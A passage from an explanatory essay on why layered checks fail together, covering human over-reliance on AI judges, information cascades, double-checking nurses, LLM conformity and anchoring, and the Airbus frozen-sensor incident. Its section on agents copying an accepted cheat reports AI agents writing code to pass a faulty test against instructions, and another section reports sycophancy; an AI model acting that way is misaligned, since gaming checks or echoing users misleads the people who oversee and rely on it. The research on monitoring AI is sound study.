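A company that measures only the engineer's accuracy would conclude that the judge had made her a better reviewer, even though she now catches fewer of its mistakes. Adopting the judge's verdicts does no harm if she can tell which ones are correct. If she adopted half of its correct verdicts and none of its wrong ones, her error rate would fall to 11%, and she and the judge would still both be wrong on only 2% of reports.

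Experiments on AI assistance need to separate cases where the AI is right from cases where it is wrong. *Over-reliance* means doing worse with an AI's advice than without it on cases where the AI is wrong.

### Annotators who see the same suggestions

People often adopt an AI's suggestions even when they would have chosen differently on their own. For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) hired 410 online workers to label quotes from recorded community discussions. Their main set had 200 quotes about health and Covid vaccination in New York, with 20 possible labels, such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people labelled each quote. Some worked unaided, and others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, shown as plain text, as text marked as coming from an AI, or already highlighted on the form.

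| Annotators who had to choose a label | Share of GPT-4's labels they chose, unaided | Share they chose after seeing them |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56% to 65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28% to 38% |

The suggestions did not save time. Unaided annotators took 54 seconds per annotation on average, and those who saw GPT-4's labels took 66 to 79 seconds, although some of the extra time went on rating the suggestions. Annotators with suggestions felt more confident in their answers. Both groups failed simple comprehension questions at about the same rate, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the result.

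Researchers use labels like these to grade models, usually with an *F1 score*, which combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that the model finds. A perfect score is 1. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of unaided annotators and 0.79 against those of annotators who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79. Each model's own labels were the same in both comparisons, so the increase came entirely from differences in the annotators' labels.

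GPT-4's suggestions may have improved some human labels by reminding annotators of ones they had overlooked. Unaided annotators found four quotes in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, but annotators who saw GPT-4's labels found 19. Schroeder and colleagues chose a subjective task, so there is no independent answer key to show which count is better. Even if the new labels are better on the whole, they aren't a fair test of GPT-4, because annotators who adopt its correct labels probably adopt some of its mistakes too. Comparing GPT-4 with another model also wouldn't have revealed the problem, because Llama's labels matched GPT-4's more closely (F1 of 0.62) than either model's matched those of the unaided annotators.

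Shared suggestions also make agreement between annotators less informative. Researchers usually treat high agreement as a sign of reliable labels, because people who work separately seldom make the same mistake by chance. Annotators who see the same suggestion may also agree because they followed it. The table below shows two annotators who each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time when unaided. With suggestions, each independently adopts the AI's answer half the time.

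| | No suggestions | Suggestions wrong 10% of the time | Suggestions wrong 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The annotators agree | 68% | 79% | 73% |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 5.9% | 5.7% | 15.8% |

Agreement rises in both cases, but in one of them the agreed answers become much less reliable. Common agreement statistics, such as Krippendorff's alpha, do not solve this because they correct for agreement expected by chance, not for agreement caused by a shared suggestion. A researcher who wants to use agreement as evidence needs at least a sample of labels from people who have not seen the AI's answers.

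### Evidence without a verdict

The harm depends greatly on what the reviewer sees. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) asked people hired online to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The researchers had also trained an AI fact-checker for this task. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a judgement. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common judgement as its answer. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave this answer.

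Ten separate groups of about 72 people rated sentences on which the fact-checker had fairly low confidence. One group worked without its help. Eight groups saw different selections from its search results, quotations, reasoning, judgement and confidence. The last group saw an argument that the sentence was accurate and an argument that it was inaccurate. The table compares three of the groups on the 280 sentences for which the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower. The last two columns and the figure of 45% are calculated from the accuracies that Jain and colleagues published.

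| What raters saw | Accuracy | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Rater and AI both wrong | Phi between their errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% | 15% | 0.10 |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% | 14% | 0.17 |
| The same, with reasoning and judgement | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% | 22% | 0.44 |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and judgement were slightly more accurate overall than unaided raters, but the difference was not statistically significant. But they did much worse when the AI was wrong, and the correlation between their errors and the AI's rose to about the level Kohli found between different model judges. Raters also over-relied on the AI when they saw its judgement and confidence without its reasoning. Seeing the judgement alone also lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong, though not by a statistically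 significant amount.

Warnings and bonuses did little to prevent over-reliance on the AI. The researchers told every assisted group that the AI could be wrong. In a further experiment, they doubled the hourly pay of anyone who was right at least 80% of the time. Unaided raters then did better on the sentences the AI got wrong (67.1%, compared with 61.4% without the bonus), but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and judgement still over-relied on it.

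Only search results and quotations together helped when the AI was right without doing detectable harm when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotations may be useful even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them. The reviewer also still has to reach her own conclusion. However, because the study tested nine kinds of help, this gain (*p* = 0.023) could be partly luck. Search results alone and the opposing arguments caused no over-reliance but didn't help either, perhaps because raters ignored them.

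A reviewer who relies on the same evidence as the AI can still fail for the same reason. If the AI's search misses the one page that contradicts a claim, a reviewer who reads only what it found will miss that page too. At the water company, an engineer who sees the log entries the judge selected is freer to disagree with it than one who sees its verdict, but she can't notice an entry the judge left out unless she also opens the logs.

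### Sending people the cases the AI is unsure about

A company can also divide cases between the AI and people instead of having people review the AI's answers. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI fact-checker's judgement when its confidence was above 62%, and used the majority vote of several raters for the rest.

| Who decides | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| Unaided people | 80.6% |
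| The AI | 87.7% |
| The AI, with unaided people on low-confidence sentences | 89.3% |
| The AI, with people who see its evidence on low-confidence sentences | 91.3% |

Dividing the work helped because the AI was right on only 60.5% of the 280 low-confidence sentences, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of unaided people and 84.5% for a majority vote of people given evidence. People could therefore improve the results on these sentences even if the AI was more accurate overall.

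Under this arrangement, sentences on which the AI is confident get only one check, because no person reviews them. The published figures imply that about 125 of the AI's 236 errors were on such sentences, which is roughly three-quarters of the errors that remain at 91.3% accuracy. To catch them, the company would need people to review some of the AI's confident answers too.

The benefit of showing evidence did not last. By a later round, the raters had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the low-confidence sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%. Seeing the evidence now made no significant difference, and the combined accuracy was 90.5% with it and 90.3% without it. Seeing the full output, including judgement and confidence, lowered accuracy on these sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Practice may also explain part of the earlier 91.3%, because people from previous rounds could take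 part in that test. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they reported results on, so the gain probably looks slightly larger than it would on new ones.

Dividing the work between people and AI added much less in a broader test. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, May 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with 420 people on tests of knowledge, fact-checking, reading and detecting deceptive AI assistants. The AI was right on 68.9% of questions and the majority of people on 49.9%. The best way of dividing the questions by confidence reached 69.3%, but the study was far too small to distinguish that 0.4-point gain from no gain.

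People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect method of choosing between their answers could have added almost nine percentage points to the AI's accuracy. People were also wrong on the rest of the questions that the AI got wrong, about 70% of the total. The correlation (phi) between people and the AI was roughly 0.3, even though these people had not seen its answers. Some of that correlation comes from combining easy tests with very hard ones. Some may also come from AI use, because Xu and colleagues let the "unassisted" participants consult AI tools as long as they did not rely on them exclusively.

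The AI's low confidence was a poor guide to which questions people should answer. It failed completely on the three deception tests, which asked whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously, because the AI was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. Adjusting the confidence scores to match average accuracy cannot fix this, since no threshold can separate right and wrong answers that have the same scores.

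Yet people had the most to add on two of the deception tests. In conversations where an assistant was secretly trying to manipulate the user, people noticed social tricks, such as steering the conversation towards someone's email address, while the AI detected technical ones, such as suspicious links. It might therefore work better to choose cases for human review by type than by low confidence. Xu and colleagues found this pattern by looking back at a small number of disagreements, so it needs testing on new cases.

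The researchers also showed participants the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, on questions where the AI had low confidence. Participants' average accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without suggestions | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Accuracy with two suggestions | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Answers that followed a suggestion | 77% | 61% |

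Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance because people followed suggestions almost as readily when the AI was wrong. It doesn't meet the stricter definition, because people's accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong did not fall. That accuracy was already low, since people working without help got about four in five of these questions wrong. The result shows that suggestions can make people more accurate without making them noticeably better at catching the AI's errors.

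A third method avoided showing people a complete answer. The AI split each question into smaller ones, and people answered those it was unsure about. This helped with fact-checking and long texts, but produced no correct final answers on the deception tests. There, the smaller questions covered the subject of the conversation, such as gardening advice, but not whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously, so the people answering them couldn't catch the problem.

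### Physicians given wrong advice

Hospitals often count on a clinician to catch an AI's mistakes. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, in a document on diagnostic safety (AHRQ), cautions that people are not always effective or consistent reviewers of AI output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial by Qazi and colleagues, is one of the clearest tests with trained professionals. In mid-2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan each worked through six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically.

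Every physician could consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside ordinary medical resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the physician's reasoning, including the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

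| | Recommendations without inserted errors | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, reasoning scores differed by 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole loss fell on the three altered cases, the physicians scored more than 20 points lower on those. NEJM Clinician, a medical digest, reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the advice had this effect even though reading it was optional.

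The trial can't show that physicians trust AI more than they trust other sources, because it had no group that received the same errors from a textbook or a colleague. A textbook with those errors might have done as much harm. This limitation matters less for a stack of checks, since the physician's errors follow the AI's either way, but it does affect the remedy. If people defer to any confident advice, replacing the AI with a human adviser won't make the reviewer independent, but asking her to record a diagnosis before she reads the advice might.

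A more serious limitation is that no group worked without AI. The comparison group received AI advice without the inserted errors, which may have raised its scores. The trial shows that bad advice is worse than good advice, but not how much worse it is than no advice, so it doesn't measure over-reliance directly. It also doesn't measure how often ChatGPT makes such errors itself, because the errors were inserted into half the cases.

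The same team later tested a way to make physicians more careful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in using AI six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

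Three language models from different families produced the ratings, so the warning itself came from a panel of model judges. The trial gives good evidence that such a panel can direct a physician's attention to planted errors. It is less clear how well the panel would work on ChatGPT's own errors, since other models are more likely to share those. If the panel missed such an error, a green light could make the physician more willing to accept it. The physicians received both parts of the nudge together, so the trial can't show how much the benchmark figure contributed.

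### Reviewers who use a chatbot without saying so

All these comparisons assume that the "unaided" person really worked without AI. The water company's engineer might paste a report into a chatbot and copy its verdict. If the chatbot runs on the same model as the judge, the engineer's review adds little to the judge's. Researchers who buy human labels or survey answers online face the same problem.

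The best direct evidence on how often online workers use AI for paid research tasks comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). The study covered 408 workers on the platform Prolific who used ChatGPT at least weekly and donated their ChatGPT histories. The researchers matched these histories to 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of the submissions, with no detectable increase over that period, but 68% of the workers had used it for at least one submission.

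Counts of workers who have ever used a language model can look alarming even when few answers are affected. Stanford's business school describes a survey of about 800 Prolific users in which nearly a third said they had used language models in some of their survey work. The share of submissions affected could still be small.

Chatbot use is much higher on some platforms and tasks. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave similar surveys about drones and privacy to 250 people in mid-2025. From signs such as pasted text, they estimated that fewer than 10% of respondents on Prolific used a language model for at least one written answer, compared with more than 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They could not identify AI-written answers with certainty, but the difference is too large for modest detection errors to explain. If four in five workers used a chatbot, independently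 of one another, every member of a three-person panel would have used one about half the time.

Researchers disagree more about how common programs that complete whole surveys without a person are. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* reports that such programs made up 11% to 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on every other platform tested. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that between 6% and 41% of respondents failed its tests for AI, depending on the platform, although 2.4% of people tested in person also failed. The first study used different tests, and the responses it detected looked more like those from older survey bots than those from language models.

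The 1% figure from Prolific may also be too low for demanding review work. Sehgal and colleagues could observe only ChatGPT use, and about three-quarters of the workers also used another AI service more than once a month. AI assistance was more common on longer and better-paid tasks, which careful fact-checking resembles more than a short opinion survey does.

Workers had little financial reason to stop using AI. Researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions, about the same share as unassisted ones, and paid for all 60 that Sehgal and colleagues could confirm had broken an explicit ban on AI. About half of the assisted submissions included ratings, multiple-choice answers or other short fixed responses. Prolific's AI detector does not examine these, so it would not examine a reviewer's approve-or-reject verdict either.

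Sehgal and colleagues recommend tracking workers across many tasks instead of judging each answer separately. The most frequent users of assistance, 5% of the workers, produced 64% of the assisted submissions, and excluding them would have cut the overall rate of assisted submissions from 1% to 0.4%.

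## What happens when each check relies on the others?

Checks can rely on one another. The water company's engineer may trust the model judge, the judge's input may include her earlier comments, and a second engineer may read the report less carefully because both have already reviewed it. Such reliance can lead a check to copy an earlier verdict or to be less thorough because other checks exist.

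Suppose two engineers each miss 20% of bad reports when they work alone. If their errors are independent, 4% of bad reports get past both. If the second engineer instead copies the first one's verdict on half of all reports, she still misses 20% overall, but 12% get past both, and the phi coefficient between their misses is 0.5. Now suppose neither sees the other's verdict, but each reads less carefully because the other is also checking, and misses 35%. About 12% again get past both, although their errors are still independent and phi is 0.

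A company would therefore overlook the slackening if it looked only at correlation, and the copying if it looked only at individual miss rates. Testing each engineer alone would not reveal either problem.

### Information cascades

Copying can be sensible for each reviewer and still make the group much less reliable. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) includes the example of a journal referee who learns that another journal has already rejected a paper and reasonably leans towards rejection. An *information cascade* begins when someone who has seen earlier decisions does best to follow them regardless of her own evidence.

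In a version of their basic model, half of all reports are good and half are bad. Each reviewer has private evidence that is right 70% of the time, independently of the others' evidence. Reviewers work in sequence and see the earlier verdicts, but not the reasons for them. A reviewer who thinks a report is equally likely to be good or bad tosses a coin.

1. The first reviewer follows her own evidence and is right 70% of the time.
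2. The second can infer the first reviewer's evidence from the verdict. If his own evidence agrees, he gives the same verdict. If it doesn't, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he tosses a coin. Both reviewers are right in 59.5% of cases and wrong in 19.5%, and they disagree in 21%.
3. If the first two disagree, the third is in the same position as the first. If they agree, they are right 75% of the time. Even if the third reviewer's evidence points the other way, they are still right with a probability of 57%, so she follows them.
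4. The fourth knows that the third would have followed the first two regardless, so the third verdict adds no information. He faces the same choice and follows too, as does everyone after him.

| Reviewers so far | Correct cascade | Wrong cascade | No cascade yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.5% | 19.5% | 21.0% |
| 4 | 72.0% | 23.6% | 4.4% |
| 6 | 74.6% | 24.5% | 0.9% |
| Eventually | 75.3% | 24.7% | 0% |

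A wrong cascade eventually forms about 25% of the time, whereas a majority of nine independent reviewers would be wrong only about 10% of the time. Each later reviewer is right slightly more often by following the others than by working alone, but the group gains almost nothing from the later reviewers' evidence.

The loss is greater in a stack, where one rejection is enough to stop a report. If nine reviewers with this accuracy worked independently, about two of every 100,000 bad reports would get past all of them. In the sequential version, the first two reviewers both approve 19.5% of bad reports, and every later reviewer approves those too.

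In the model, misses and false alarms are equally bad. A reviewer who worried more about misses might need more approvals ahead of her before she ignored her own evidence. Cascades are fragile because they rest on very little information. A reviewer with better evidence or a new public fact can break one. If reviewers could see one another's evidence as well as the verdicts, a long enough run of contrary evidence would correct the error.

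### Guards who expect others to act

People may make less effort even when they can't see anyone else's verdict. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could make the sites less secure, partly because of *social shirking*, in which people do less because they expect others to do the job. Ghaffarzadegan describes a related effect in which people in an unclear situation look to one another, see that nobody seems concerned and conclude that nothing is wrong.

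In Sagan's illustration, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the result depends heavily on this assumption. Each new guard might instead reduce the others' effectiveness by 15% or 5% of its current level. The table shows the chance that every guard fails under each assumption, if their failures are otherwise independent.

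| Guards | No shirking | 5% less effective per added guard | 15% less effective per added guard | 15 points less effective per added guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 8.3% | 13.1% | 16.0% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 3.4% | 9.6% | 16.6% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 8.5% | 24.0% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 8.3% | 44.4% |
| 6 | 0.02% | 0.5% | 8.8% | 100% |

In Sagan's version, two guards are best and six are useless. Bunn finds this implausible because many sites employ large guard forces. Adding guards may even make each one more effective. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned. A larger force might persuade them to stay.

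Nobody had published data that could settle the question. Bunn proposed collecting some from mock attacks, but guards know when an exercise is under way and are less likely to shirk during it. In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, shirking made additional guards less useful and increased the damage from infiltrators.

### Two nurses checking one dose

Hospitals provide better data because many require two nurses to check a medicine before one of them gives it. In an *independent* double-check, each nurse verifies the drug, dose and other details separately. In a *primed* double-check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, such as by reading out the dose she expects.

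Most double-checks in practice appear to be primed. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) reports observations of 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. Of the 3,563 doses that hospital policy required nurses to double-check, they checked 92.5% with priming and only 1% independently. The required checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21).

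When double-checking was optional, the doses that nurses chose to double-check had fewer errors (odds ratio 0.71, interval 0.54 to 0.95). Nurses may take a check more seriously when they have chosen to do it, or more careful nurses may choose it more often. The two results may be consistent, since the wide interval for required checks includes the benefit seen for optional ones. Only 231 of the required checks were missing or incomplete, leaving a small comparison group.

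A randomised trial with 82 nurses, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026), tested genuinely independent checks in simulated wards. The researchers planted errors in the medication sets and compared how many errors nurses caught alone and in pairs. The last column below shows what pairs would catch if both nurses worked as well as they did alone and their misses were independent.

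| Nurses | Caught by one nurse | Caught by a pair | Expected from an independent pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| At least five years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |

The second check clearly helped. Among all nurses, a pair gave about as much protection as 1.4 independent checks, and experienced pairs came close to the protection expected from two.

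Among less experienced nurses, pairs caught fewer errors than single nurses, although the difference was not statistically significant. Correlated errors alone can't make a pair worse than one of its members, so if the drop is real, the nurses must have checked less well in pairs. The researchers also found more direct evidence of this, since less experienced nurses caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers.

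In an earlier simulation, *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), double-checking also caught more errors but still missed many. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies and judged the evidence insufficient. Only three reported whether the checks were independent or primed. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices agreed that good studies were scarce but defended selective use of independent checks. That seems reasonable, since most of the disappointing evidence from real wards concerns checks that were not independent.

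### Models that change their answers

Language models often abandon a correct answer when they see other models give a wrong one. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tested 23 models with downloadable weights by asking them each question twice, first alone and then with scripted answers from other models. When four others all gave the same wrong answer, models switched to it on 22.8% of the general-knowledge questions they had got right alone, 54.8% of the hard science questions and 71.0% of the short factual ones.

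Lucky guesses explain some of this, because a model that guessed has little basis for keeping its answer. Hussain and Nielbo therefore looked separately at answers that models had kept when only one other model disagreed. When four other models disagreed, the models still gave up 14.7% of these answers on general knowledge questions and 34.4% on science questions.

A model that never changes its answer can't benefit from correction. The most effective published instruction for resisting pressure helped models keep 7.9 percentage points more of their correct general-knowledge answers, but it also made them accept 15.3 points fewer corrections. Asking models to reason before answering improved both figures on subjects where they could reliably work out the answer. On other subjects, it had the same drawback as the other methods. Reasoning seems to help when it gives the model its own evidence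 to weigh against the other answers.

Other experiments give more reassuring results. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, found that 12 models followed seven wrong peers in 13.3% of trials, and in 6.7% when they reasoned first. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every frontier model tested conformed, but hardly at all to answers far from its own. According to *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), herding shrank or disappeared when agents had to infer others' opinions from a discussion instead of reading a count of votes. The last result is less reassuring for a stack of checks, because software often passes earlier verdicts along as labels or scores.

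Scripted answers also can't show whether models start cascades by themselves. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, had agents choose and recommend songs from their titles and lyrics, with or without a running count of earlier recommendations. For 12 of 13 models, when the counts were visible, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to independent agents did. Most models herded more than people had in a similar experiment, and reasoning models generally herded less than the others. But choosing a song has no correct answer, so the experiment measures how strongly early choices influence agents, not whether agents miss errors.

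Model judges respond to earlier scores in a similar way. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 texts, sometimes with a random low score presented in the prompt as an earlier evaluation. Seven models gave lower scores when they saw it, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points. Every earlier score was below the pass mark, so this test could show extra rejections but not whether models would wrongly accept more bad texts. In a second test, on company data with human labels, a wrong earlier label blocked 48% of error corrections and turned about 10% of correct judgements into wrong ones.

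Telling the judges to disregard the earlier score did not reduce its overall effect, although it improved accuracy on the company data. Warnings worked better in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), where judges had missed errors because they relied on an incomplete record. Once warned, Gemini and GPT-5.5 went back to the original texts and caught most or all of those errors, but their false alarms also rose to about the same level as when they had no record.

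Agreement between a judge and a fixed rule can mislead for the same reason. *Who Makes the Decision?* (2026), an audit of software that monitors cryptocurrency transactions, points out that both may read the same earlier score. Their agreement may then add no information beyond that score.

A person's stated opinion can influence a model too. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. Hussain and Nielbo cite research in which models gave up correct answers under pressure from people, and other research in which targeted training reduced sycophancy. If the water company's engineer tells the judge that a report looks fine and asks whether the judge agrees, the judge's approval may partly repeat her opinion. She may then mistake it for independent confirmation and stop looking.

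### Agents that copy an accepted cheat

A check that misses something can also change the behaviour of the agents it checks. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated.

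Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, where an automatic check labelled code as accepted if it passed the tests. Once the record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In other experiments, which varied the label on the same cheat, copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. This suggests that agents partly treated acceptance as permission. They also learned from the cheat how to pass a test that they could not pass honestly.

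Cheats sometimes spread even after an AI reviewer rejected them. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest teammates helped much more before a cheat was accepted than afterwards. In one experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning when the teammate's cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was labelled "accepted".

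The effect varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but on a second, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, and all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test. Vaid usually planted the first cheat.

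These results concern the agents being checked, not the checks. The immediate effect is more bad cases. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of cheats. If 7% of 1,000 submissions are cheats, 7 get through. If an accepted cheat raises that share to 94%, 94 get through, even though the reviewer's miss rate hasn't changed.

The distinction becomes less clear when agents review one another's work. An agent that learns from the shared record that a cheat is acceptable might use it in its own code and approve it in a teammate's. One accepted cheat would then raise both the number of bad cases and the miss rate. Vaid's reviewer ran on the same model as the agents that cheated and still rejected nearly every cheat, which gives some reason for optimism. It is unclear whether a reviewer that had seen other cheats accepted would be as strict.

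### A closed labelling loop

People and models can also come to rely on one another over months through training data. Suppose the water company trains its judge on reports that engineers have labelled as good or bad. Engineers working alone catch only 40% of one subtle kind of bad report. Since they label most of these reports as good, the judge learns to approve them all.

The company then shows engineers the judge's verdicts while they label the next batch, and the engineers adopt the verdict on half of the reports. They now catch only 20% of the subtle bad reports. The engineers now agree with the judge more often, so the company concludes that the judge is accurate. They also agree more with one another, so the company concludes that their labels are reliable and retrains the judge on them. Reassured by the higher agreement, the engineers adopt the judge's verdict on three-quarters of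 the following batch.

| Batch | Subtle bad reports an engineer catches | Engineer agrees with the judge on them | Two engineers agree on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled without help | 40% | 60% | 52% |
| Half of verdicts adopted | 20% | 80% | 68% |
| Three-quarters of verdicts adopted | 10% | 90% | 82% |

Both measures of agreement improve with every batch while the engineers catch fewer of these reports.

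There is evidence for separate parts of this loop. Annotators in a study by Schroeder and colleagues moved towards GPT-4's labels, which raised the model's score. Hashemi and colleagues cite work by Glickman and Sharot suggesting that feedback between people and AI can amplify small biases more than feedback among people does. How quickly the whole loop would degrade real labels is less certain.

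The company would not find its mistake by collecting more labels of the same kind, because the judge's verdicts influence the engineers and the engineers' labels train the judge. A laboratory test of the water could reveal the mistake if neither the sample nor the test depended on the plant's own records.

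## Can one fault or one act of tampering mislead several instruments?

Instruments can fail together, just as people and models can. If the water company adds two more chlorine analysers to the same narrow sampling line, a clog that distorts one reading will distort all three, and anyone with access to the line could falsify all three.

In real cases, shared points of failure have included ice in the sensors and a stolen password. Evidence that did not depend on the shared point usually exposed the error, though often too late to prevent the harm.

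### Two frozen sensors on an Airbus

On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 with 109 people on board left Bilbao for Munich in the rain. Three sensors measured its *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. If this angle is too large, the wings stall, so the aircraft's computers lower the nose when the measured angle passes a limit. Each sensor had a small vane that turned with the airflow.

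The *Interim Report* (2015) from the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, reconstructs the flight. About eight minutes after take-off, with the outside air at −35°C, two of the three vanes froze within about a minute of each other. The flight recorder showed constant values of 4.2° for one and 4.6° for the other. The third vane kept working.

The frozen values did no harm at first. But the limit falls as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound, and by 8:03 it had dropped to 4.2°, below the computers' figure of 4.5° for the angle. When the co-pilot switched off the autopilot, the computers lowered the nose, and the aircraft was soon descending at about 4,000 feet a minute. The commander stopped the descent by pulling the control stick all the way back, and then had to hold it more than halfway back to stay level.

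The computers checked for a faulty sensor by comparing each value with the average of all three and rejecting any that was too far from it. Suppose the true angle was 1.5°. The average of 4.2°, 4.6° and 1.5° is about 3.4°, so the frozen sensors are 0.8° and 1.2° away from it and the working one is 1.9° away. If the computers allow a difference of 1.5°, they reject only the working sensor.

Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014* emphasises this rule, under which the computers took two similar values as correct. The BFU's timings show that the computers rejected the third sensor about a minute after the dive began, so the rejection did not start it. They had been calculating the angle from only the first two sensors anyway, as they always did unless they had rejected one of those two. The third sensor could have helped only by revealing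 a fault in the other two, but under the rule the computers treated the disagreement as a fault in the third.

The error then misled the people trying to fix it. The crew reported a fault message about the third sensor, and technicians on the ground suggested switching off the unit that processed its signal if necessary. The crew did so, but it had no effect. The aircraft had also sent the technicians the separate values from all three sensors, and when they reviewed these, they suspected that the first two had frozen. Nearly an hour after the dive began, the crew switched off the unit for the second sensor. This disabled the automatic protection, and they could fly normally again.

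All three sensors were the same model and had flown through the same rain and cold. The BFU examined them at the manufacturer and found no contamination or damage that would explain the blockage, so it is unclear why two froze and the third did not.

Maintenance can also disable two sensors at once. In 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed near Perpignan, France, killing all seven people on board. Workers had rinsed the aircraft three days earlier, and according to the Flight Safety Foundation, water that got into two of its angle-of-attack sensors froze during the flight.

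After the Bilbao incident, Airbus told crews to switch off two of the three units if the same thing happened again, and the European regulator made the procedure mandatory the next day. The procedure gave pilots a way to override the sensors but didn't make the sensors any more independent.

### When a majority vote makes matters worse

A vote among three sensors helps if most faults affect one sensor at a time. Suppose each sensor either raises an alarm or does not, so any two wrong sensors agree. Let *P*₁, *P*₂ and *P*₃ be the shares of the time when exactly one, two or three sensors are wrong. The majority is wrong for *P*₂ + *P*₃ of the time, and the average sensor for (*P*₁ + 2*P*₂ + 3*P*₃)/3. Subtracting one from the other gives

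majority's error rate − average sensor's error rate = (*P*₂ − *P*₁) / 3

The vote is therefore worse than a single sensor whenever faults in exactly two sensors are more common than faults in exactly one. *P*₃ cancels because the vote and the single sensor are both wrong when all three sensors are. In the table, each sensor is wrong for 100 hours in both columns.

| Out of 10,000 hours | Faults mostly separate | Faults mostly in pairs |
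|---|---|---|
| Exactly one sensor wrong | 270 | 60 |
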